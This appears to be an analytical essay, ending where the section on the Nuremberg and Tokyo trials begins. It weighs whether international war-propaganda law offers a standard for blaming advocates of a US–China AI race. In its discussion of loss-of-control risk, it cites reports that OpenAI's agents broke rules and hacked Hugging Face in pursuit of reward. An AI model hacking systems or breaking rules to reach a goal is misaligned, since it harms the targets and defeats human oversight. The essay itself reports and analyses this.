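# War propaganda law as a standard for blaming advocates of a US–China AI race

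## AI race advocacy and the comparison with war propaganda

*America's AI Action Plan*, released by the Trump administration on July 23, 2025, is the US national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Its cover carries the words "Winning the Race", and its text opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It then says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap benefits that are "economic and military", as Asia Times quoted it. The government's *AI Action Plan* web page opens with the same line about the race but calls the benefits "economic and security". The plan goes on to recall the space race and says it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race too.

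The plan's release coincided with the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an account of one meeting there from Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the American think tank New America. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan, with that first line, made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is weak evidence, since it is one unnamed person's remark reported second-hand, but it illustrates a worry that critics of the race have voiced for years. The plan was received better in the United States, at least according to the White House, whose press release *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (July 24, 2025) collected praise from across the technology industry.

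Politicians, executives and essayists had been making the same case to the American public since about 2017. Their critics reply that this talk helps create the danger it describes, because a rival that hears Americans speak of a race may start racing. If the critics are right, some of the speakers may deserve blame, but it is not obvious what standard to judge them by.

The law has a longer history with a related kind of speech, propaganda for war. Article 20(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires states to prohibit it. The tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo tried propagandists after the Second World War. Many legal systems also punish incitement, which is speech meant to get others to commit a wrong. In all three fields, lawyers have had to decide when a person who only talked shares the fault for what others, sometimes whole governments,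 then did. Anyone who wants to blame a race advocate faces the same question. But the comparison has limits. When Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told the new president in a newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", he was using a metaphor and asking for a technology policy.

### What race advocacy is

Race advocacy is speech urging a country to treat AI as a contest with a rival state that it must win. The term does not cover an analyst who only reports that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones, because she isn't urging anything. It also excludes the commercial rivalry among OpenAI, Google and other companies, though their executives often discuss both contests together. The speaker must also want the country to win. A senator who seeks public money for AI is a race advocate if the aim is to keep China from getting there first, but not if the reason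 is that AI might cure diseases.

People who fit this description disagree about much else. According to Transformer, several officials under President Biden believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance. They tried to hold China back by cutting off its supply of advanced chips. Several of President Trump's advisers think AGI is nowhere near. To them, winning means that the world runs on American technology, and some would rather sell chips to China than see it build its own. Yet the premise is now widely shared. Fortune (2026) reported that technology executives and lawmakers at the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington in March 2026 treated the AI race as an existential battle, even though they agree on little about regulation.

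Chinese leaders and scientists can be race advocates too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes President Xi Jinping telling the country in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and the computer scientist Gao Wen calling AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the *People's Daily*.

### From speech to harm

The harm that critics have in mind passes through other people's decisions, roughly in this order:

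1. Advocates convince their own government that safety rules are a handicap and that it must hold the rival back.
2. The rival state reads the talk, and the measures that follow, as hostile.
3. The rival starts to race as well.
4. With both sides in a hurry, the contest ends in war or in AI systems that nobody controls.

This sequence centres on what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which then arms in turn. This can happen even if neither side wants a fight. The idea that talk alone could start the process is fairly old for the field. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethics guidelines, warned of risks from the "AI race narrative" as well as from an actual race, and credited the point to a 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

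There is a good deal of evidence that the race argument affects regulation. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win, and he documents it in hearings, executive orders and corporate filings. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which never became law. Its supporters warned that without it America would lose the AI arms race to China. OpenAI told the government that state rules might undermine national security, and Google asked for federal legislation to override them. *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues that Transformer draws on, traces how technology companies have used the race with China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter rules. By Transformer's count,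 OpenAI's filing for the Action Plan mentions China more than thirty times and invokes it in every proposal.

The clearest example of the argument being used in a single decision comes from 2026. President Trump was due to issue an executive order on May 21 under which developers could submit advanced models to federal agencies for review before release. He postponed it, telling reporters that "we're leading China" and that he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). On June 2 he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review thirty days before release. However, Ferguson, following Politico, attributes the delay to opposition from David Sacks, the White House's former AI "czar", so Trump's stated reason may not have been the decisive one.

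The same doubt applies to the rest of the record. A company that dislikes regulation will use whichever argument works in Washington, and it would dislike regulation even if China had no AI industry. Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in the capital that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the idea of an arms race as "a critical asset for US AI firms" that wins them government patronage. Both remarks suggest that the argument itself has some effect on policy, though neither measures how much. The argument has not persuaded the public, judging by a poll Ferguson cites in which 76 percent of Americans said AI needs regulation.

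Race advocacy also does not always push towards lighter rules. In his farewell address, Biden insisted that America and not China must lead the world in AI, but he also asked for safeguards. The race advocates around him favoured export controls, which are a heavy form of regulation. So the first step describes what some advocates do with the argument, but does not follow from the argument itself.

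Abiri objects on different grounds. He accepts the aim of national security but argues that deregulation defeats it, partly because no lead lasts. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If he is right, the advocates who campaign against safety rules are mistaken even by their own standards, but that does not by itself show that they are at fault.

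There is less evidence that race advocacy has made China suspicious. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was pursuing technological hegemony and "maliciously" obstructing the progress of others. He was complaining about conduct rather than rhetoric. Nine months earlier the Biden administration had restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which gave China reason enough for suspicion without any speeches. The Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American controls and China's response, which also concerns government measures.

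Holding speakers responsible therefore requires showing that their words caused the measures or did some further damage. There is a partial case that they caused the measures. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal body chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, urged tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. According to Transformer, the commission influenced both the 2022 controls and the choice of officials who carried them out. There is little evidence of further damage beyond the participant in Shanghai.

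The clearest example of one country's words alarming the other is a Chinese document that alarmed Americans. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles took notice at once, and Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race from that moment. Critics say the Action Plan is having much the same effect on Beijing. The Chinese example makes it more believable that one country's plans can alarm the other in this way, but it also means that the first provocation, if it was one, was not American.

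Distrust may not be the only obstacle to cooperation. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from 2023 to 2025 and found that the Chinese word for safety, which also means security, appears alongside "stability", while in American texts "safety" appears alongside "robustness" and "reliability". Two governments that mean different things by the word could fail to agree on AI safety even if nobody urged a race. Still, by the spring of 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Transformer.

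The claim that China will race because Americans say they are racing is so far a prediction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make it cautiously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, writing that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold. China's July 2023 rules on generative AI offer one faint sign of this. They dropped the blanket licensing of an earlier draft, which some scholars read as an attempt to give Chinese firms an edge, although the rules kept security assessments and strict controls on content. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

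The last step rests on proposed mechanisms, since no race to AGI has yet run its course. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of weapons, leaving less time for decisions in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might believe they would win a war. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. Taiwan, whose status is already in dispute, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise argues that the American approach risks triggering conflict. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, however, that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research.

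Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the new danger. Developers do not yet know how to ensure that an advanced AI system pursues the goals they intend (the alignment problem). A race would leave less time to solve this problem, encourage secrecy and discourage joint research. As evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 investigations into how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. How far such behaviour would go in a much more capable system is disputed, and they quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar that found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that it is absent.

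Some advocates share the fear. Schmidt, Wang and the researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote in 2025 that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. Their statement is relevant to the question of what race advocates knew.

The advocates can also argue that holding back could lead to harm. An authoritarian state could reach superintelligence first and use it to make its rule permanent, a fear that Rendall and colleagues call reasonable. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner adds that the United States needs a healthy lead so that it has time for extra alignment work. Critics can reply that this requires a government willing to use its lead for safety, and requires China not to respond in the meantime. But the critics' account of how a race leads to harm also depends on guesses about how the two governments will behave. A critic who dismisses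 the advocates' account as speculation should treat the later steps of his own the same way.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

It matters a good deal whether the race is real. Warning of a race that is already under way may serve the public even if it raises tensions, whereas a false alarm may help to start a race.

Transformer sets out the case that China is approaching AI differently. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The state has made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a serious national AGI project would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI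 raised about $2 billion over several funding rounds and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. *The most dangerous fiction*, an essay by Ó hÉigeartaigh that Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence was constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage to the same effect, which describes the existing race to AGI as one among mainly American companies.

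By contrast, the 2017 plan and the statements by Xi and Gao are openly competitive. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that talk of superintelligence was beginning there too. Abiri warns that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules.

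The public evidence favours the sceptics, with two reservations. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, though a large concentration of chips would be hard to hide. The sceptical sources are also less independent than their number suggests, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for the same point. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has funded some of the institutions in its story.

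The dispute is partly about the goal of the race. China clearly competes in AI, both as an industry and as a source of national strength. Advocates who say that Beijing wants to lead the world by 2030 are repeating Chinese policy, but the public evidence does not support the claim that Beijing is running a crash programme for superintelligence. The sceptics' findings do not refute the Action Plan's opening line, which refers to dominance in AI rather than AGI, though they may undercut what other advocates say.

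### Liability, blame and criticism

Legal liability arises when a court or another authority applies an existing rule to a person and imposes a penalty or damages. It requires proof, a procedure and the force of the state. Moral blame is a judgement that a person is at fault, and its degree depends on their culpability, meaning what they intended, knew and should have known. Its sanctions are social, such as losing trust in the speaker, asking for a retraction or declining to appoint them to the next commission. Criticism is milder than either. Criticising a speech means saying that it is mistaken or harmful, which leaves open whether the speaker did anything wrong. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology that challenges the picture of AI as a zero-sum contest between two superpowers, presents itself as criticism in this sense.

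Whether a claim is wrong, whether the speaker deserves blame for it, and whether the law should punish the speaker are separate questions. Suppose an analyst studies the evidence honestly, says publicly that China has a secret AGI programme, and turns out to be wrong. She deserves criticism and perhaps nothing more. If an executive then repeats her claim to help him win a contract, after his own staff have told him it is false, he deserves blame even if no court would ever hear the case. For race advocacy, the practical question is about blame, and a person who opposes both censorship and prosecution can still find the law's distinctions between speakers useful in answering it. Some of those distinctions concern fault. Others exist to keep the state from punishing too readily, and there is no reason to expect the two kinds to be equally useful to someone who has no power to punish.

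### What a standard of blame has to do

A usable standard must first specify what the advocates did wrong. "Contributing to a dangerous race" is too broad because it describes an outcome to which many people contribute, including the engineers who build the models and the investors who pay them. The wrong might be urging an unlawful war, which race advocates do not usually do. It might also be lying about a rival or being careless about provoking one. Until an accuser picks one of these, the accusation amounts to a disagreement about policy.

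The standard must also separate guilty speakers from innocent ones, which is difficult because both may use the same words. Transformer concedes that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. A financial interest does not prove guilt, since a chip executive may sincerely believe claims that benefit his company. The standard has to consider evidence outside the text, such as what speakers had read, whether they corrected themselves when the facts changed, and whether they told their investors the same thing they told Congress.

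Blame comes in degrees, but criminal verdicts are mostly limited to guilty or not guilty. A president who makes the AI race part of national strategy has more influence than a member of Congress who repeats the phrase after hearing it at a conference, and more advisers to help him judge whether it is true. Under a standard with only two verdicts, both would be judged the same or one would escape blame entirely.

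Finally, the standard has to apply equally, whatever the speaker's country or cause. If calling AI a contest for the commanding heights is a fault in Washington, it is also a fault in the *People's Daily*. Evidence will be harder to get in the Chinese case, but the definition of fault should be the same. The standard also covers opponents of racing. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuses those who warn of imminent and dangerous AI of having helped drive the race themselves, by giving the companies free publicity and helping to convince the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. This is his opinion, and he does not measure the effect. But his charge is of the same kind as the one against race advocates, that speech, perhaps sincere, did harm through other people's decisions. If good intentions excuse the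 people he accuses, they must also be some defense for a race advocate who honestly fears a Chinese victory.

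## What Article 20 of the Covenant prohibits

Article 20(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is one sentence long: "Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law." The rest of the Covenant mostly lists freedoms that governments must respect, including freedom of expression in Article 19. Article 20 is unusual because it obliges governments to ban certain speech. (Its second paragraph does the same for incitement based on national, racial or religious hatred.)

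The Covenant does not define "propaganda" or "war". Aswad notes in *Propaganda for War & International Human Rights Standards* (2023) that neither word appears elsewhere in the treaty, so the other articles do not clarify them. English dictionaries describe propaganda as the deliberate spreading of ideas to promote a cause, often with some bias, which fits most election campaigns. It is unclear whether the speech must be false, or whether "war" includes civil wars and attacks by terrorist groups. Under the broadest reading, a speech that teaches Americans to think of China as an enemy is propaganda for war, but under the narrowest, hardly any speech about AI comes close to qualifying.

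### From Soviet proposal to treaty clause

Delegates to the United Nations argued over the clause from 1947 to 1961, and its main sponsors were the Soviet Union and its allies. Aswad takes this history from a 2007 book by the legal scholar Michael Kearney. The Soviets said they wanted to check the warmongering of "a press serving the interests of the armaments industry". Critics of AI companies now make a similar complaint. The Soviets also pointed to Nazi propaganda, which was a stronger argument. Western delegates suspected that governments would use such a ban to silence their opponents. Lebanon's representative argued that only the greatest possible freedom of expression could counter a state's own propaganda.

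The suspicion had some basis. Socialist countries passed eight laws "On the Protection of Peace" in 1950 and 1951. According to Richter's *International Legal Responses to "Propaganda for War" in Modern Warfare*, the authorities generally used them to block Western criticism as "warmongering" and to punish dissidents as helpers of the militarists. The Soviet Union jammed Western radio stations on the same pretext until the late 1980s.

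The UN Commission on Human Rights' draft of the article dealt only with hatred. According to drafting papers collected by the University of Virginia School of Law, Brazil proposed adding "the prevention of war propaganda" to the grounds on which Article 19 allows a state to restrict speech. This would have allowed governments to restrict war propaganda but not required them to. Sixteen countries then proposed an amendment requiring states to ban it, which a General Assembly committee took up on October 25, 1961.

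The UN General Assembly's *Draft International Covenants on Human Rights* (1961) records that meeting. The American delegate, Mrs Tillett, said she could have accepted the phrase "propaganda for war" if it had remained linked to incitement to violence. Without that link, she wondered whether newspapers that had just reported the explosion of a very powerful bomb could be accused of war propaganda. The press of the country that set off the bomb had apparently not mentioned it. The same question would arise today for an analyst who reports that a Chinese AI model has caught up with its American rivals. Uruguay's delegate said that people often use "war propaganda" to mean whatever contradicts their own government's foreign policy. India's delegate answered that the goal was clear and that national courts could handle the interpretation. The Soviet delegate demanded a roll call to make every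 country take a public stand.

The paragraph passed by 53 votes to 21, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Japan and the Nordic countries voted against it. China's recorded abstention came from the government in Taipei, which held the Chinese seat at the time, so it is not evidence of Beijing's view.

Several delegations that had lost the vote explained their positions the next day, according to another UN General Assembly record. Norway's delegate, speaking for five Nordic countries, warned that one country might condemn as war propaganda what another praised as support for a good policy. Lady Tweedsmuir, for Britain, thought the clause could give a government an excuse to forbid journalists from commenting on its foreign policy. Ecuador's delegate said that conflicts of interest, not propaganda, caused wars, and that governments themselves produced most of what might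 count as propaganda. His doubt about causes also applies to advocacy of an AI race.

### Five readings of the clause

Others have since had to define the terms that the delegates left undefined. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 11* (1983) has the best claim to authority because the Committee's independent experts monitor the Covenant, although their comments do not bind states. Irene Khan, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, interpreted the clause more narrowly in an August 2022 United Nations report on disinformation in armed conflict. The General Court of the European Union interpreted it more broadly in *RT France v Council* (2022), a case about Russian state television. Among scholars, Kearney and Aswad have worked on the clause at most length.

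| Interpreter | Speech covered | War covered |
|---|---|---|
| UN Human Rights Committee | All forms of propaganda "threatening or resulting in" the war | Aggression or breach of the peace contrary to the UN Charter |
| Kearney | Incitement, and arguably speech that prepares for a future war or obstructs a peaceful settlement | Aggression |
| United Nations Special Rapporteur | Incitement, and only before the war starts | Aggression or breach of the peace contrary to the UN Charter |
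| General Court of the European Union | Incitement to a future war, and sustained support for one already under way | War contrary to international law |
| Aswad | Intentional speech likely to lead to imminent war | Aggression only |

Interpretations of "war" in Article 20 nearly agree. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, and aggression is the gravest breach of that rule. In 1974 the General Assembly listed examples of aggression, including invading or attacking another country, blockading it, and sending armed groups into it to commit serious acts of force, but added that an incident may be too minor to qualify. Force is lawful when the Security Council has authorised it or when a state acts in self-defence, which the Charter allows "if an armed attack occurs". The UN Human Rights Committee accordingly says that states need not prohibit advocacy of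 self-defence, or of a people's right to self-determination and independence.

The weak point in this near-agreement is the phrase "breach of the peace". Aswad wants the UN bodies to drop it or limit it to aggression, because the Security Council has found threats to the peace in humanitarian crises, outbreaks of disease and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and any of these might turn into a breach. Someone could argue that Article 20(1) covers advocacy of an AI race because a race will spread dangerous AI systems and this breaches the peace. Aswad's limit would rule out that argument. The limit seems right, since a ban on war propaganda that also covered speech about epidemics would no longer have much to do with war.

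The disagreement about whether "propaganda" covers more than incitement is deeper. Kearney's strongest evidence is that the delegates did not accept proposals to ban "incitement" to war, which suggests that they wanted a wider word. The Centre for Law and Democracy's *Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression* (2022) treats the question as unsettled. The 1961 record weakens Kearney's inference. India's delegate recalled that he had once suggested the words "incitement to war" for Article 19, and that many delegations had feared they would restrict freedom of information too much. The Americans complained that the clause was too broad because it lacked a link to incitement. Some of those who disliked the word "incitement" therefore wanted less restriction. Aswad reports that the legal scholar Richard Collins considers the history unclear enough to justify reading "incitement"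 into the text.

ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, objects that Kearney's wider version would cover every state that tells a flattering story about its own war effort. Richter considers this objection weak, because a government can praise its army without undermining the chance of a peaceful solution. He also quotes Manfred Nowak, a leading commentator on the Covenant, who says propaganda consists above all of "incorrect or exaggerated allegations of fact", and who also includes simplistic value judgements as intense as incitement. An executive who exaggerates China's progress towards superintelligence might meet the part of this definition about facts, but the exaggeration would also have to favour a war.

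In more than forty years the Human Rights Committee has done little to settle any of this. According to Aswad, by 2023 it had not decided any individual complaint centred on Article 20(1). It reviewed more than 130 government reports between 2011 and 2022 and usually did not address the subject, even when it examined Russia in the year Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Legality, legitimacy and necessity

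Aswad bases her definition on Article 19(3), which limits how far a state may restrict speech. Any restriction must pass three tests, and the Human Rights Committee confirmed in 2011 that these tests also apply to restrictions under Article 20.

1. *Legality.* A law must set out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what they may say and for officials not to make up the rule as they go.
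2. *Legitimacy.* The restriction must serve one of the aims on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. *Necessity.* The state must choose the measure that burdens speech least, check that it works, and keep the burden in proportion to the benefit.

A national law that merely repeated the words "propaganda for war" would pass the test of legitimacy, because preventing war is a proper aim. Aswad thinks it would fail the test of legality, because the phrase is too vague. A UN expert made the same objection to a Jordanian law against speech that would "disturb its relations with a foreign state", and a statute against advocating an AI race would need similar wording. Aswad thinks the law would also fail the test of necessity, because it would apply however unlikely or distant the war was. While war is only a distant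 possibility, a government has time to publish the facts, answer the propagandists and stop producing propaganda of its own. Aswad concludes that a state may ban only intentional speech that is likely to lead to imminent war.

Aswad supports this with a parallel case. The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination requires states to punish the "dissemination" of racist ideas and, like Article 20(1), does not mention likely or imminent harm. The committee that monitors it nevertheless tells courts to consider what the speaker intended, how probable the harm was and how soon it might follow. The committee's chief drafter on this point explained that intention matters because the committee wanted to rule out liability without fault. Aswad argues that imminence has more to do with what else a government could have done.

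Her reading would leave the clause with little effect. Propaganda usually works slowly, and most of the persuading is over by the time a war is imminent. Kearney (2005), in *The Prohibition of Propaganda for War in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, argued that the provision could play a major part in preventing war, but a ban that begins on the eve of an invasion won't prevent much. Kearney (2016), in *On Propaganda for War and Contemporary International Law*, replied to the complaint about vagueness. He noted that states which object to the lack of a definition of war propaganda have readily passed severe laws against speech that supports terrorism without agreeing on what terrorism is. That is a double standard, but Kearney concedes that the terrorism laws have also done damage, so they are a poor argument for similar laws against war propaganda.

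War propaganda laws are still open to abuse. Khan's United Nations report mentions that Kyrgyzstan prosecuted an independent news outlet for war propaganda because its article on the border conflict with Tajikistan departed from the official version.

### Russian television and support for an ongoing war

*RT France v Council* is the best-known case in which a court has relied on Article 20(1). On March 1, 2022, five days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Council of the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in the EU. RT France sued, and the Grand Chamber of the General Court dismissed its case on July 27. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-125/22* (2022), this was the first Grand Chamber ruling under the expedited procedure.

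The judges first examined who controlled RT France. The Russian state budget provided almost all its funding, and the group's editor-in-chief had spoken of using it in wartime as an "information arm" against the West. The judges then reviewed its coverage. In the weeks before the invasion, the channel carried articles and interviews about "ethnic cleansing" in the Donbas and "imminent atrocities" by the Ukrainian army. From the first morning of the war, its studio guests described the offensive as defensive, limited and preventive. One called it a "police operation", and the presenter made no comment.

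The General Court of the European Union decided the case mainly under the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights and used Article 20(1) as further support. It reasoned that because the clause refers to "any" propaganda for war, it includes "continuous, repeated, and concerted statements in support of an ongoing war", especially when they come from an outlet that the aggressor state controls. Critics object that the court used Article 20(1) but ignored Article 19 of the same treaty. They include Aswad and the scholars whose commentary is summarised in the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *RT France v. Council*. But Baade, in *EU Sanctions Against Propaganda for War*, considers the prohibition of war propaganda the only viable justification for the ban.

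Unlike the court, Khan confines the clause to the period before a war, partly so that a country under attack can rally its people. But that reason applies only to the country under attack, and the Committee already excludes advocacy of self-defence from the prohibition. Richter, whose earlier article she cites, says that none of her sources supports the limit. He has the stronger argument on the text, although Aswad would still resolve the doubt in favour of free speech.

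RT's guests constantly described the invasion as self-defence, but the judges in the case looked at the invasion itself. Anyone who applies Article 20(1) to an American or Chinese speaker has to do the same, because nearly everyone who favours a war calls it defensive.

On July 2, 2026, the Court of Justice ruled that the EU sanctions on RT also cover a free website funded by donations, according to the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET in *Суд ЄС постановив, що заборона RT поширюється і на безкоштовні сайти*. A German criminal court had asked whether the people who ran such a site counted as "operators", and the judges answered that profit, scale and duration make no difference. As reported, the ruling concerns the meaning of the sanctions and seems to add nothing to the 2022 argument about Article 20(1).

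Even the General Court's version, the widest that a court has adopted, requires an unlawful war. Race advocacy supports no such war.

### Whom the clause binds

Article 20(1) requires states to prohibit war propaganda by law, and in Aswad's view a civil penalty is enough. Because the obligation falls on states, a senator or an executive cannot violate it directly. They could only break a national law that implements it, and neither the United States nor China is obliged under Article 20(1) to pass one.

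The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes part of a country's obligations under a treaty. The reservation says that Article 20 does not authorise or require the United States to restrict speech protected by its Constitution. Aswad counts seventeen countries, most of them European, that attached a statement of this kind to the clause, and she found no objection from other members. Kearney says these reservations "effectively neutered" the clause. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Under the general law of treaties, it should not act to defeat the Covenant's purpose, but it has no duty to carry out the individual articles. Macau is a partial exception because the Covenant applied there before Portugal handed the territory over to China, and Macau's government has told the Human Rights Committee about a law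 against incitement to war.

The Covenant does not require the United States or China to ban war propaganda, and their citizens commit no offence under it by spreading such propaganda.

A reservation does not decide whether the conduct is wrong, because a government can have good reasons for refusing to promise to punish something it condemns. In 1961, for example, Mrs Tillett said that the United States strongly opposed all propaganda inciting to violence or war. Japan's delegate wanted war propaganda prohibited and voted against the clause solely because of its vague wording, which she feared governments would use to suppress information. These declarations are modest evidence, since it is easy for a diplomat to say she opposes war. But the stated objections were to the drafting, to the clause's place in a treaty about rights, and to the powers it would give governments. None of the speakers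 argued that a person who promotes an unlawful attack does nothing wrong.

Governments have also condemned such propaganda in documents that give no one the power to punish it. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political commitment rather than a binding treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and most European countries pledged to refrain from propaganda for wars of aggression against one another. China did not participate.

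An earlier General Assembly resolution, from 1947, goes further than most readings of Article 20(1). It condemns propaganda "either designed or likely to provoke or encourage any threat to the peace". This formula is too broad to be a good standard of blame, though a critic of race advocacy may prefer it because it requires neither intention nor imminence and covers mere threats. A newspaper that truthfully exposed a rival's weapons programme would be likely to provoke a threat to the peace, and so might a human rights group that documented a massacre.

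Article 20(1) has moral force because aggression kills people without lawful excuse. Someone who deliberately helps to bring it about shares responsibility for the deaths, whether or not his country has ratified any treaty. The article therefore has moral force only against people who promote an unlawful war.

### Outbuilding China and bombing data centres

Suppose an executive tells Congress that America must build more data centres than China, train better models and keep its most advanced chips at home. He is urging spending and trade restrictions, not the use of force, so Article 20 does not prohibit his speech under any reading in the table. Kearney's wide version comes closest, since he might be preparing the public for a later war or persuading it that no settlement with Beijing is possible. But preparing people for a war of aggression involves more than making them fear a rival. An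 accuser would have to show that the speaker had such a war in mind, and most race advocates present the lead they want as an alternative to fighting. Court cases about rearmament bear on whether a call to build weapons differs from a call to build data centres.

Two well-known proposals discuss the use of force. In March 2023, *Time* published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if it is built with anything like present methods. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training large AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement, and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept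 some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

"Superintelligence Strategy", which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, treats attack as a form of deterrence. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks and, if these fail, move on to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states are already in this position and recommend keeping it stable, for example by building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance how the sides would escalate.

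Both proposals come closer than race advocacy does to what Article 20 literally prohibits. An airstrike on another country is armed force, and it is unlawful unless the country consents, the Security Council authorises it, or it responds to an armed attack. Training an AI model is not an armed attack. A loose precedent is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in June 1981, which Israel defended as a way to stop an Iraqi nuclear weapon. The Security Council condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter, and later that year the General Assembly called it aggression. The cyberattacks in "Superintelligence Strategy" are harder to classify because lawyers disagree about when damage to computers amounts to force.

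Whether either text counts as propaganda for war depends on whose interpretation of Article 20 is used. Under Aswad's, neither would count, because no moratorium exists to enforce and publishing a magazine article was unlikely to lead to bombing. Under Khan's, they probably wouldn't count either, since neither urges an attack on a particular country now. Under the Human Rights Committee's wording, "threatening or resulting in", an accuser has an argument, but not a strong one. Only Kearney's interpretation would give the accuser a serious case, which is that the two texts accustom readers to the idea of preventive attack.

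Yudkowsky's defence is that he proposed enforcing an agreement. He addressed governments, did not endorse private violence, and later explained that politics rests on force and that writers should say so without euphemism. If every country complied, there would be no bombing. Such enforcement could be lawful, because treaty members can consent to it beforehand and the Security Council could authorise action against a non-member. The United States and China can each veto such action, but his plan needs their agreement anyway. The legal problem arises if a group of states bombs a non-member without the Council's approval, which his text allows for. The size of the danger he fears is a reason to change the law, but it does not show that the law already permits such a strike.

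Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can say that they describe a danger more than they recommend it, and that deterrence succeeds when no one has to carry out the threat. Governments have relied on nuclear deterrence for decades, and few people would call every strategist who explained it a propagandist for war. But the Charter forbids threatening unlawful force as well as using it, and publishing a ladder of escalation may make its most extreme steps seem normal. The threats might also fail to deter, and both sides have nuclear weapons. Still, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang intend to prevent an attack, which is much better than intending to cause one.

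This result is awkward for anyone who wants to call race advocacy war propaganda. Yudkowsky opposes the race, and his article calls people who talk of arms races fools, yet Article 20(1) comes closer to prohibiting what he wrote than what the executive who wants America to win said. That doesn't make the rule absurd, because it concerns the promotion of unlawful force, and an advocate can make the world more dangerous without promoting that. The same person can also engage in both kinds of speech. Schmidt and Wang have both urged America to win, and both signed a strategy that includes strikes on data centres. If Article 20(1) prohibits any of this, it prohibits the part about strikes.

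## The trials of propagandists at Nuremberg and Tokyo

Article 20(1) binds governments, but the courts after the Second World War judged individuals. Several defendants had spent much of their careers writing, broadcasting or telling newspapers what to print. The Covenant did not yet exist and war propaganda was not itself a crime, so prosecutors had to show that a speaker had taken part in some other crime.

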